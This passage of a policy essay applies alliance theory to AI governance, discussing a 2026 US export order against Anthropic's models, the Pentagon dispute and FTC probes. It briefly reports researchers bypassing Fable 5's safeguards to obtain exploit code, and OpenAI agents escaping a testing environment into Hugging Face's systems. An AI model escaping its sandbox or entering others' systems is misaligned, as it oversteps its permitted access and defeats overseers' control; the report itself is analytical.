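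Other scholars dispute the finding about democracies. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies may be less reliable allies, because voters and leaders change and a new majority may not want to fight for an old promise. Kurt Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies last longer, but an alliance can last without its members helping each other in a war. The selection problem makes this dispute hard to settle. Storm cites research showing that alliances untested by war tend to include more democracies and more trade between members. If those are also the firmest alliances, a study of wars will make democracies look less reliable than they are.

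The finding about change seems most useful for AI. A new president can reverse a government's policy on testing, and a company's priorities may shift when it replaces its chief executive, sells shares to the public or pulls ahead of its rivals. The finding about democracies is much less useful for judging companies, which have no voters and can often change course after one board meeting.

Companies' promises of support may be less reliable than treaties because they are easier to make. A state that makes a military alliance may have to win a vote in its legislature, station troops abroad and plan with foreign officers. A chief executive can promise support in a social media post, so many who don't mean to give it can still promise it. Companies have also broken promises that were easier to keep than these. However, nobody has counted how often companies keep their promises to support one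 another, so the comparison with treaties is unconfirmed.

### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026 a sudden US order tested several partnerships. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme that helps them find and fix weaknesses in software. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release.

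Researchers at Amazon, a partner in Glasswing, then found a way round them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, said the White House had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined.

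On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for the company. In his letter, he expressed fear that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, which saw the letter. The order took effect at once, and because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it turned both models off for everyone.

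Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. The company also disputed the danger. It later tested eight other models, including a Chinese one, and found that all could produce the same exploit. The company ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. The government's fear also seemed reasonable, because a safeguard that fails once may fail again, and officials had to decide before they knew how far the technique would reach.

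On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and agencies, all of them American. On 30 June it ended the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the US government earlier access to its most powerful models, staff to work with the government's testers, and computing capacity for their research.

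### What foreign partners lost

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been seeking a place in Glasswing for months. European officials had travelled to San Francisco in late May to work out terms, and Anthropic had offered the agency a place, the first for a European body. The order then prevented Anthropic from carrying out its offer, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the EU lost access, but The Next Web describes only an offer.

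The British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of hospitals and companies had lost a tool they were using for research. Chatham House notes that the restrictions also applied to safety institutes outside the United States. Britain's institute had spent those first days looking for ways round Fable's safeguards, and one of its researchers had publicly reported "substantial progress" towards a general method. The order therefore shut out foreign testers while they were still finding weaknesses.

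Allied governments protested but imposed no penalty. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026) quotes the commissioner Henna Virkkunen calling Europe "a trusted partner". G7 leaders met Amodei and other company heads that month, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, says they did not discuss the order.

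Some opposition came from inside the United States. The Stack reported that more than 60 American cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Magazine UK reported that Legion, a legal software company, went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access.

All this may have helped, but Anthropic's direct talks with Washington seem to have mattered more. The order ended after the company changed its safeguards and offered the US government closer cooperation, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did.

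European politicians also concluded that their countries should depend less on American companies. Two French party leaders called the episode a wake-up call and urged support for European developers such as Mistral. Britain has announced a £500 million fund for domestic AI, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya says no British model yet competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A government with no alternative to these models can object to losing access, but it has little it can threaten in return.

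The end of the order did not fully restore the earlier relationships. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations received it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first major model not to reach the institute before release. Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time. British officials thought the company was falling into line with the Trump administration, and feared other American developers would also become more protectionist.

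The British government did not criticise Anthropic and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 that month, when it was no longer the newest version.

Studies of military alliances mostly focus on whether an ally was willing to help, though a willing partner can also be prevented from helping. In June, Anthropic had offered in good faith to help ENISA, but an order from its own government then made that help unlawful.

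### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

An earlier dispute over military use of Anthropic's models tested whether anyone would defend a developer that kept to its own limits. Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for confidential military work, according to the German broadcaster DW. In contract talks, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons.

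The department wanted the models for "all lawful uses". According to S&P Global, it argued that a private company could not dictate how the government used its tools in a national security emergency. This is a serious argument, since elected officials answer for the military's actions, which the law already limits. Anthropic held that it could refuse to sell its product for certain uses.

The government then went much further than finding another supplier. On 27 February 2026 the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to exclude the company from the defence industry, and in early March his department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company sued, arguing that the measures could cost it billions in revenue.

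In a preliminary ruling on 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures. She wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" that the official reasons were a pretext for unlawful retaliation (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). But the accompanying order (Lin, 2026) leaves the department free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House reports that some experts see this as a response to the lawsuit, which was still in progress in early July. A court could therefore block the measures against Anthropic without restoring its government business.

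Anthropic's rivals did little for it in public. RUSI describes OpenAI, Google and others as "largely quiet" and says they were seeking their own deals with the US security establishment. They had not promised to defend Anthropic, so they broke no agreement. They may have disagreed with the limits Anthropic set, or helped in ways that nobody reported.

Even rivals that shared Anthropic's view would have had a reason to take the work. Suppose three of them would each gain 6 from a military contract, or 8 if all three refused and the government had to accept common limits. A rival that refused while another accepted would gain nothing. As in the assurance game, each would refuse if it were certain that the other two would. But if it thought each of them 80 percent likely to refuse, independently of the other, the chance that both would is only 64 percent. Refusing would then be worth about 5.1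 on average, less than the 6 from accepting. A firm joint promise could remove the doubt, although competition law may not allow rivals to make one.

Anthropic's best protection may have been that its models were hard to replace, an advantage a smaller developer might not have had. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, use Mythos in operations against adversaries.

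After the June order, Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to work with Anthropic on a common way to rate how serious it is when someone gets round a model's safeguards. The draft scores each bypass on what an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. The companies give up little by doing this, but it could help the next developer in Anthropic's position. RUSI argues that without shared standards each company has to negotiate with the government alone, and that a company already under pressure has little power to refuse.

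### What to check before relying on a partner

A member should first imagine that a crisis has begun and check whether the promise makes clear which event triggers the duty, what the partner must do and by when. "We will support members that pause" is too vague. A clearer clause might require members to hold back any comparable model for 60 days after a partner reports a serious incident and stops its own release. The clause should also say who receives a warning first, because a government that is warned directly can issue an order before the developer has had a chance to fix the problem.

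Judging a promise of support also means checking whether anyone could stop the partner from giving it. A foreign testing institute would ask whether the developer needs an export licence, whether the developer's government has agreed to the access in writing, and how much notice the institute would get before losing access. If the government has not agreed, the developer can promise only to try to provide access.

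A member should also work out what the partner would gain by doing nothing. A rival that could take over a punished company's contracts has a reason to stay quiet, and so does a company that needs the government's goodwill. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have harmed Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Companies announce such plans, so a member may learn of them months in advance.

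A partner's record is useful only if it sometimes helped against its own interests. Five years of routine meetings are weak evidence of what it would do in a crisis. A developer that delayed a profitable release because a tester asked for more time has given much better evidence. One refusal may have a special cause, so a better test for Britain's institute will be whether Anthropic gives it the company's next major model before release. Members should repeat these checks after an election, a change of chief executive or a large shift in who leads the field, when old promises are most likely to fail.

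If a member doubts that its partners will keep their promises, it can ask for some of the help in advance. A testing institute could ask for access to the current model now, along with the computing time and staff it needs to finish its work, instead of accepting a promise about the next model. Developers that expect to pause together could pay into a fund beforehand, so that the first to pause does not have to wait for its rivals to decide whether to help.

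## Limiting the disputes a member can be drawn into

A firm promise of support makes a party a better partner, but it can commit that party to disputes it would rather avoid. Suppose a developer promises to defend any partner that a government punishes for setting safety limits. If the government then punishes a partner for refusing a military contract over a limit the developer thinks unnecessary, the developer must either enter a damaging dispute with the government or break its promise.

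### The dilemma between allies

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, explained why reducing the risk of abandonment by an ally tends to increase the risk of entrapment in that ally's disputes. An ally that is sure of support has less reason to look for another partner, but it may become more stubborn with its enemies. A state that promises little can restrain its ally by threatening to stay out of a war, but the ally may leave.

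An explicit promise to defend an ally deters an enemy better, but a vague one gives a state more influence over the ally. A government would therefore like the enemy to expect it to fight and the ally to doubt that it will. It cannot safely tell them very different things, because diplomatic messages leak.

The main factor in the choice is how much each ally depends on the other. A state depends directly on an ally whose help it needs to defend itself, and indirectly on an ally it must keep an enemy from taking over. Before 1914, Germany could defend itself against Russia, so it needed Austria-Hungary's help less than Austria-Hungary needed Germany's. But Germany could not let Russia conquer Austria-Hungary, so a German threat to stay out of a war between them was hard to believe. The choice also depends on how explicit the promise is, how far the allies share the interests at stake, and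 how they have behaved in recent crises.

The ally that needs the alliance less can bargain harder. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) note that weaker allies usually worry more about abandonment and stronger ones about entrapment. In AI, a small testing institute that relies on developers for access is the weaker ally, and a developer with the leading model is usually the stronger one.

Snyder compared Europe in 1904–1914 with NATO during the Cold War. Before 1914, several states of similar strength needed one another and could still change partners. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, understood that closer ties with France and Russia alarmed Germany, but he feared losing both partners if he tried to reassure the Germans. In the crisis of 1914 he avoided a clear commitment, and his warning that Britain could not stay neutral came too late to affect Germany's decisions. Historians still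 disagree about whether a clear stance either way would have prevented the war. Snyder later examined 22 episodes of bargaining between allies in the decades up to 1914 in his book *Alliance Politics* (1997).

During the Cold War, NATO's European members needed American protection, and the United States could not let the Soviet Union dominate Europe, so neither could plausibly change sides. The allies therefore had little fear of being abandoned and could quarrel for years over how to treat the Soviet Union without breaking up the alliance.

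A drafter can ask whether each partner could leave for an agreement with someone else. A few equally strong developers that could each make a separate deal with a different government would be more like the European powers of 1914. If they all relied on one state for chips, they might complain about that state constantly but stay in the agreement.

Having several equal powers can also produce the opposite failure. Christensen and Snyder (Jack, not Glenn), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), asked why European states followed their allies into war in 1914 but left one another to face Germany in the 1930s. They call the first pattern chain-ganging, after prisoners chained together, and the second buck-passing. Before 1914, governments wrongly thought that attackers had the advantage, so they feared an ally might collapse unless its partners joined in at once. By the 1930s they thought,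 also wrongly, that defenders had the advantage, so each expected its allies to hold out and hoped they would do the fighting.

Developers may make the same calculation about a partner in trouble. They have a reason to join the dispute at once if they think a government order will ruin the partner within weeks and that they will be next, but they have a reason to wait if the partner can survive a year in court. When the Pentagon acted against Anthropic in early 2026, Anthropic's rivals mostly waited, although they had never promised to intervene.

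### How often alliances draw states into wars

A member can be drawn into a dispute when its partner takes risks because it expects help. Even if the partner does nothing reckless, the member may join only because it made a promise or fears for its reputation. Lind (2016) explains in *Article Review 52* that some scholars follow the political scientist Tongfi Kim, who in 2011 used "entanglement" for the whole category and "entrapment" only for disputes caused by an ally's aggressive behaviour. Others often use the two words interchangeably.

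In a 2015 study, Michael Beckley looked for entanglement in all 188 military disputes that involved the United States from 1948 to 2010. He found some sign of it in 18 of them, which belonged to five larger conflicts. His summary in War on the Rocks, *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, lists these as the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in those conflicts, he found other important causes. He also found four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it broke a commitment or held an ally back.

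Lind first objects to Beckley's definition of entanglement. Beckley counted a case only if an alliance made American leaders depart from the national interest, but leaders can come to see the alliance itself as a national interest. American planners argued that the United States had to fight in Vietnam to stay credible with Japan and NATO. Beckley called this "self-entrapment", since the NATO allies did not want the United States to intervene. Lind replies that fear of losing credibility is one of the main ways alliances entangle their members.

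She also points out that Beckley looked closely at only the 18 suspicious disputes. The other 170 include the Korean War, when American officials worried that failing to fight would damage their alliances in Europe, and the Cuban missile crisis, when they worried about Berlin. Even a short list of disputes can be alarming if one of them is the Vietnam War.

*Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research for the American policy institute RAND, concludes that entanglement contributed to American involvement in the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two Taiwan Strait crises, though it was never the only cause. It finds no case in which the United States fought a war for an ally emboldened by an American promise. Entrapment in Kim's sense therefore seems rare for the United States, while entanglement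 through reputation seems more common than Beckley's count suggests.

The rarity may be partly due to precautions. Priebe and colleagues note that the United States has allied with states it considered risky, but tried to limit the danger by attaching conditions to its promises. Its record therefore does not show that unconditional promises are safe, and a chief executive who promises support in a social media post has taken none of these precautions. The United States is also strong enough to refuse its allies. A small evaluator or a middle-sized country may find that harder, although Japan managed to stay out of American wars for decades.

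### What support is worth and what it costs

Suppose five developers promise to support one another. Each has a 10% chance each year of a serious dispute, such as a government order against it. A developer would lose 100 if it faced the dispute alone and 40 if its partners supported it, and it would lose 10 each time it helped a partner.

A member saves 60 in one year out of ten, or 6 a year on average. Each of its four partners has a 0.1 chance per year of needing help that costs the member 10, so the member pays an average of 4 a year. Joining therefore leaves it better off by an average of 2 a year.

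Joining brings a member a benefit of 6 if its partners always keep their promises. If their support arrives only with probability *r*, the expected benefit falls to 6*r*, while a member that keeps its own promise still loses 4. Joining is then worthwhile only if *r* is at least two-thirds, which is higher than the 50 percent rate at which Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that military allies kept their promises in wartime.

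Support can also encourage a partner to provoke disputes. Suppose a partner could gain 60 by provoking a regulator, perhaps by releasing a product that the regulator has warned against. Alone, it would lose 100 in the resulting dispute, so it would hold back. With support, it would lose only 40, so the provocation would be worthwhile. Benson (2013) compares alliances to insurance contracts, which also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss.

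If this partner's yearly chance of a dispute rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the expected cost of helping all four partners rises from 4 to 7. That is more than the benefit of joining, even though every partner is completely reliable. The members can bring the expected cost back to 4 by excluding disputes that a partner starts.

| Situation | Benefit a year | Cost a year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners always help and none provokes disputes | 6 | 4 | 2 |
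| Support arrives two-thirds of the time | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One partner provokes disputes | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| The agreement excludes provoked disputes | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| As above, but partners wrongly refuse 40 percent of genuine requests | 3.6 | 4 | −0.4 |

The last row shows how a protection against entrapment can bring back the fear of abandonment. A partner that does not want to help can falsely claim that the member in trouble provoked the dispute. That member is then no better off than if the partner had broken its promise.

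Members can give some help to a partner that provokes a dispute without encouraging it to do so. If their help cut the partner's loss from 100 to 70, the partner would still lose more than the 60 it hoped to gain, so it would have no reason to start the dispute. A rule of partial support may be easier to keep than a rule of no support, because members can follow it without letting a partner collapse.

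The example leaves out deterrence, which is the main purpose of most military alliances. If the promise of support made opponents half as likely to start a dispute with any member, each member would be better off by 6 a year instead of 2. Benson adds that some extra boldness can strengthen deterrence by making opponents more careful, so a treaty should not try to remove all of it. But it is uncertain whether a group of developers could deter a government this way. A government might hesitate if it relied on their models and could not easily replace them.

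### Wording a duty of support

In Snyder's account, a term that lowers one of the two risks raises the other. Shelton (2010), in *Alliance Risk Tolerance and Regime Type*, argues that some terms move both in the same direction. Adding members raises both, because more partners can cause trouble and more can leave the work to others. Stating exactly when the promise applies should lower both, because each side knows what it has accepted. Shelton argues from theory and does not test the claim against wars, but it is a good starting point for a drafter.

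In 2020, Russia declined to fight for Armenia against Azerbaijan because its treaty with Armenia covered only Armenian territory and the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh. The limit kept Russia out of the war, and Armenia could have known about it in advance from the treaty. An AI agreement might similarly limit support for a member to cases where a public authority has penalised it in writing for keeping a safeguard on an agreed list, since anyone can check whether that has happened.

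*Crafting Commitment*, Leppo's 2025 dissertation, examines two features of alliance treaties, precision and institutionalization. Precision is how tightly the wording limits a state's interpretation of its duties. Institutionalization means shared rules and structures, such as bases or a joint command. Leppo argues that weaker states want precision because they fear abandonment, while stronger states prefer vague promises and shared structures that they can control.

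Both sides can get part of what they want. The Philippines pressed a reluctant United States for firmer guarantees in the talks that led to their 1951 treaty, and made progress by dropping its demand for larger reparations from Japan. After the Korean War, South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, asked for automatic support in any conflict and for help in reuniting Korea by force. The United States feared that he would restart the war, so it wanted a vaguer promise and more control over the forces in the area.

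Leppo also tested precise wording in an experiment with students at the University of Georgia. When the terms were precise, the students expected a broken promise to do more harm to the reputation of the United States, and they felt more strongly that it had to help its ally. They felt this obligation less strongly if the weaker ally was trying to renegotiate, though precise terms reduced this effect. Student opinions are only modest evidence of what a government would do in a crisis.

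A second survey, of South Koreans, suggests a limit to what treaty wording can achieve. Respondents who read that the stronger ally had elected a leader hostile to the alliance trusted that ally less and wanted less military integration with it, but they did not want more precise terms. Leppo argues that they expected such an ally to abandon them whatever the treaty said.

Vague wording does not reliably keep a member out of disputes either. An informal promise is easy to deny, but it has no agreed point at which support stops. The United States kept its promise to Taiwan vague so that Taiwan could not start a war and expect American help, but it still became involved in the 1958 crisis. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* explains that leaders may join a conflict because they fear that doing nothing would damage their credibility. Britain had no treaty with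 the Ottoman Empire when it began to intervene against Russia in January 1854, and it ended up fighting the Crimean War.

A duty to consult before members have to give support allows them time to learn what happened and to talk a partner out of making things worse. But consultation alone may not be enough. The ANZUS treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States commits its parties to consult if one of them is under threat, but does not explicitly guarantee help. Clarke (2025) argues that this ambiguity encouraged Australia to prove its loyalty in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, in the hope that the United States would help it in return. An AI agreement should therefore define the duty to give support and require consultation to end on a fixed date with a decision about that duty.

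A cap limits both what a partner can demand and what a member can receive. Suppose the agreement in the earlier example caps each contribution at 5 instead of 10, and one partner still provokes disputes. The yearly cost falls from 7 to 3.5. If half the help saves half of the 60, the benefit falls to 3, and joining is still not worthwhile. If the first half of the help saves 45 of the 60, the benefit is 4.5 and joining is worthwhile. Caps therefore suit help that is most useful early on, such as emergency legal advice or a few engineers in the first week.

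The effect of joint bodies is harder to judge. Shelton expects them to raise the risk of entrapment because they make a promise harder to escape. Leppo expects them to lower it because they can stop one ally from acting alone. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on when the body gets involved. A committee that reviews a partner's plan before a confrontation can prevent the dispute, but one that only organises support afterwards makes it harder for members to refuse to help.

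Another reason for care is that, in Leppo's data on two-country defence pacts since the Second World War, pacts with more precise terms and more shared structures were associated with more military conflict, the opposite of what he expected. States that expect conflict may form deeper alliances, or deeper alliances may make their members bolder, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

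A clause could oblige each member to provide up to 500 hours of legal and technical work to a partner penalised for keeping a listed safeguard. The partner would have to warn the other members before refusing a government's demand, and they would have five days to consult. The duty would not cover disputes the partner caused by breaking the agreement. If members disagreed about whether this exclusion applied, an outside panel would decide within ten days.

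The drafter must also specify what happens during those ten days. If support starts immediately, members may help a partner that does not deserve it, but waiting for the panel may leave a partner with a good case without help when it needs it most. A sensible compromise is to start with the forms of help that require less from members and hold back the rest.

### Chip controls and China's response

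Oversight of AI can also draw states into disputes through trade. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips, and the equipment used to make them, to China. China could still have bought much of that equipment from Japan or from the Dutch company ASML, so the United States pressed Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls. Japan began restricting exports of 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began restricting exports of some of ASML's more advanced machines that September.

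On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It cited national security and said the measure was not aimed at any particular country, though many observers saw it as retaliation for the chip controls.

No defence treaty obliged Japan or the Netherlands to restrict these sales. Both governments also gave their own security reasons, so they may have partly shared the American interest. Whether this was entrapment depends on what they would have done without American pressure. They would probably have moved later or restricted less, though this cannot be confirmed.

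If Japan and the Netherlands were entrapped, the stronger partner drew in the weaker ones, whereas most American scholars worry about weaker partners drawing in the United States. The United States could penalize them for refusing because much foreign equipment contains American technology. In December 2024 it extended its own controls to more equipment made abroad but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, so one benefit of going along was that their companies stayed under their own governments' rules.

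China's licences applied to exports to every country, so Dutch and Japanese buyers would have needed them even if their governments had refused to join. The extra harm from joining was therefore smaller than the total harm from China's measure. This would change if China singled out one country, and China would have a reason to choose the member it could hurt most easily.

Members of an export control agreement can fix the list of restricted goods and require consultation before anyone asks to extend it, so that accepting the first controls does not commit them to all later ones. They can also agree in advance to share the losses from retaliation, for example by keeping a common stock of the metals that an opponent might withhold. The member with the most to lose then has less reason to leave, and the member that wants tougher controls bears part of those losses.

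### Evaluators and investigations of developers

An evaluator can also be drawn into a developer's dispute with a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has been investigating AI companies after a series of incidents in which models entered other organisations' systems. On 30 September, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating the evaluator METR as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had helped both companies analyse incidents.

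The reports about METR are less definite than that headline. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* relays a Reuters report that the FTC was expected to examine METR. The FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites Axios as reporting that demands to outside organisations would follow. On 26 October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

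Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (early November 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands for testimony, but it does not say that METR did. It also notes that an investigation is not an accusation. METR therefore seems likely to face questions, but by then nobody had reported that it had received a formal demand.

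METR did nothing to provoke this and never promised to defend the developers. It became involved because it has information that an investigator wants, which is closer to entanglement than to entrapment in Kim's sense. The FTC also has a good reason to ask. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that records showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, and an outside group that has studied such incidents may be able to say whether he is right.

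A dispute could still place a heavy burden on an evaluator. Its staff would have to spend time dealing with lawyers and documents, and developers may tell it less if they expect a regulator to read its notes. METR can probably afford the lawyers, since it raised $71 million in donations in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. A smaller evaluator might have to stop its other work.

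Political disputes can spread from a developer to its evaluator in the same way. El Destape reports that David Sacks, the president's technology adviser, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. On 15 October, the day after the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic, the company announced that METR staff were working inside it, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Closer access should make METR's findings better informed, but it may also make Anthropic's critics more suspicious of METR. Working with several developers gives an evaluator some protection, because it is then not identified with any single company's disputes.

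A contract between a developer and an evaluator cannot exempt the evaluator from a regulator's lawful demands. It can specify whether the evaluator must tell the developer about a demand, and which notes the evaluator keeps and for how long. It can also bar the developer from withdrawing access because the evaluator answered truthfully. An evaluator that refuses developers' money could pay its legal costs from an independent fund to which several donors have already contributed.

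### Where the comparison with war fails

In an AI dispute, unlike a war against an enemy outside the alliance, the opponent may be a government that belongs to the agreement and has lawful power over the other members. No company should promise to help another disobey a court. A promise of support should cover only lawful help, such as expert evidence, legal arguments or a refusal to take over a partner's contract.

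A developer drawn into a dispute can also decide to give 500 hours of work and then stop, whereas a state that joins a war cannot decide beforehand how many soldiers it will lose and may not be able to stop when it wants to. Caps are therefore easier to keep in AI agreements than in military ones, and entrapment need not be ruinous if the members set the limits early.

It is also harder to say who started an AI dispute than who started a war. Even when governments disagree about who provoked a war, somebody usually ordered the first attack. When OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, there was no reported decision by the company to attack. If a clause excluded only deliberate provocation, the partners would still have to support a member whose carelessness had caused the dispute. The exclusion should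 depend on whether the member had carried out the tests and safeguards it had promised. Its partners can check that from records made before the incident, without guessing at intent.

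## Making a promise of restraint costly to break

A developer that has promised to hold back a model will often want to release it anyway, so its partners need a reason to believe the promise. In the prisoner's dilemma between two developers, a penalty of more than 2 points made restraint the better choice. A real penalty may have to be much larger than the gain from a breach, because the partners may never notice it. If a developer gains 30 by releasing early and its partners have a 60 percent chance of finding out, it will keep its word only if it expects to lose more than 50 if caught.

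### Costs paid in advance

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a leader to convince other states that a threat or promise is serious. The leader can spend money now, for example by mobilising troops, which Fearon called "sinking costs". Or the leader can arrange to suffer later for backing down, for example by making the threat in front of voters who would punish a retreat, which he called "tying hands". In his model, leaders generally do better by tying their hands, even though this makes it harder for them to back down and so makes war more likely.

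A cost paid in advance does not by itself make a promise harder to break, because the money is gone either way. At most, it is evidence of what kind of party is making the promise, and in AI it may not be even that. In the earlier assurance game, an honest developer gained 2 if its rival also showed restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, a dishonest developer, which meant to race whatever happened, gained 4 if its rival showed restraint. The dishonest developer would therefore pay more to win its rival's trust, and a fee of 3 would deter only the honest one.

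The developer should therefore give up something in advance that it needs less if it intends to keep its promise. For example, it could cancel an order for chips, which it needs less if it means to pause than if it means to race. Cancelling would also slow a later breach. This is only a proposal.

Companies already spend money to support regulation. In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei said that Anthropic intended to give "substantial financial backing" to its proposals on model testing and job losses, partly to show that it was serious. A company that planned to avoid testing would be unlikely to pay for a law requiring it. But a company might also support such a law because it expects its rivals to find compliance harder, and stating an intention to spend costs it no money until it follows through.

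A penalty that applies only to a breach doesn't burden a party that keeps its promise. But the penalty still applies if circumstances change. A developer that promised to pause may find that pausing now does harm, perhaps because its unreleased model could help defend against an attack. It must then either accept the penalty or keep a bad promise. Drafters can write exceptions for such cases, but a developer that wants to release its model can also use each exception as an excuse.

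### Deposits and hostages

In 1983, the economist Oliver Williamson compared some business guarantees to hostages. A supplier that builds a factory for one customer is in trouble if the customer cancels. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over something it would lose by cancelling.

In the example above, a deposit of just over 50 would remove the gain from an early release. If the developer keeps its promise and gets the deposit back after a year, it loses only about 2.5 in earnings, assuming it could have earned 5 percent elsewhere. However, if a panel wrongly found honest members guilty one time in twenty, they would lose another 2.5 on average.

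Williamson also saw that whoever holds a valuable hostage may be tempted to keep it, so the best hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. If the other members shared a forfeited deposit, they would profit from a guilty verdict. The money should therefore go to others, such as victims of AI incidents, and an outside panel should decide the case.

Deposits are still only a proposal in AI oversight. One difficulty is that a leading developer might gain billions from an early release and would hesitate to tie up a deposit large enough to offset that gain.

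Anthropic's existing arrangement with METR puts part of the company's reputation at risk, rather than money, because Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. METR has little reason to damage that reputation unfairly, since its own standing depends on its accuracy.

### Letting someone else decide

Many governments let an independent central bank set interest rates, because politicians are tempted to cut rates before an election. A developer could similarly leave the decision to release a model to someone who gains nothing from the release and whom the developer cannot overrule.

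Anthropic has done part of this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough. If they rely heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve the risk report too. The trust can also demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers.

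The board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so it could remove the trust's veto. The trust has some influence over the board because it appoints some of the directors, but this protection would be stronger if any change in the trust's powers required the trust's consent.

Delegating decisions to a public authority would be harder to reverse. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that the company has also argued that governments should have the power to intervene when a risky system is about to be released. These are only proposals, and the sudden US export order of June 2026 shows that an authority the company cannot overrule may act before it has all the facts.

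### Public reputation

Reputation protects a promise only if somebody notices the breach and cares enough to act. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that this kind of pressure is stronger than people think. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

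This is his own account, but AI researchers are scarce and can leave, so companies have a reason to listen to them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates praise a practice only because they want a job at Anthropic. Rivals may then overestimate how much researchers care about it.

Employees can also see more than customers. Anthropic promises to share complete risk reports with at least 200 of its staff, to let staff report breaches anonymously, and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These commitments make it harder to break a promise quietly.

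A vague promise puts less of a developer's reputation at risk. Altman did not define the "employee-like access" he had promised, so when researchers called OpenAI's programme too narrow, the company could reply that it expected to deepen the arrangement, as Boise State Public Radio reported. A promise to give a named evaluator access to listed systems by a fixed date would have made that reply harder to give.

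### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

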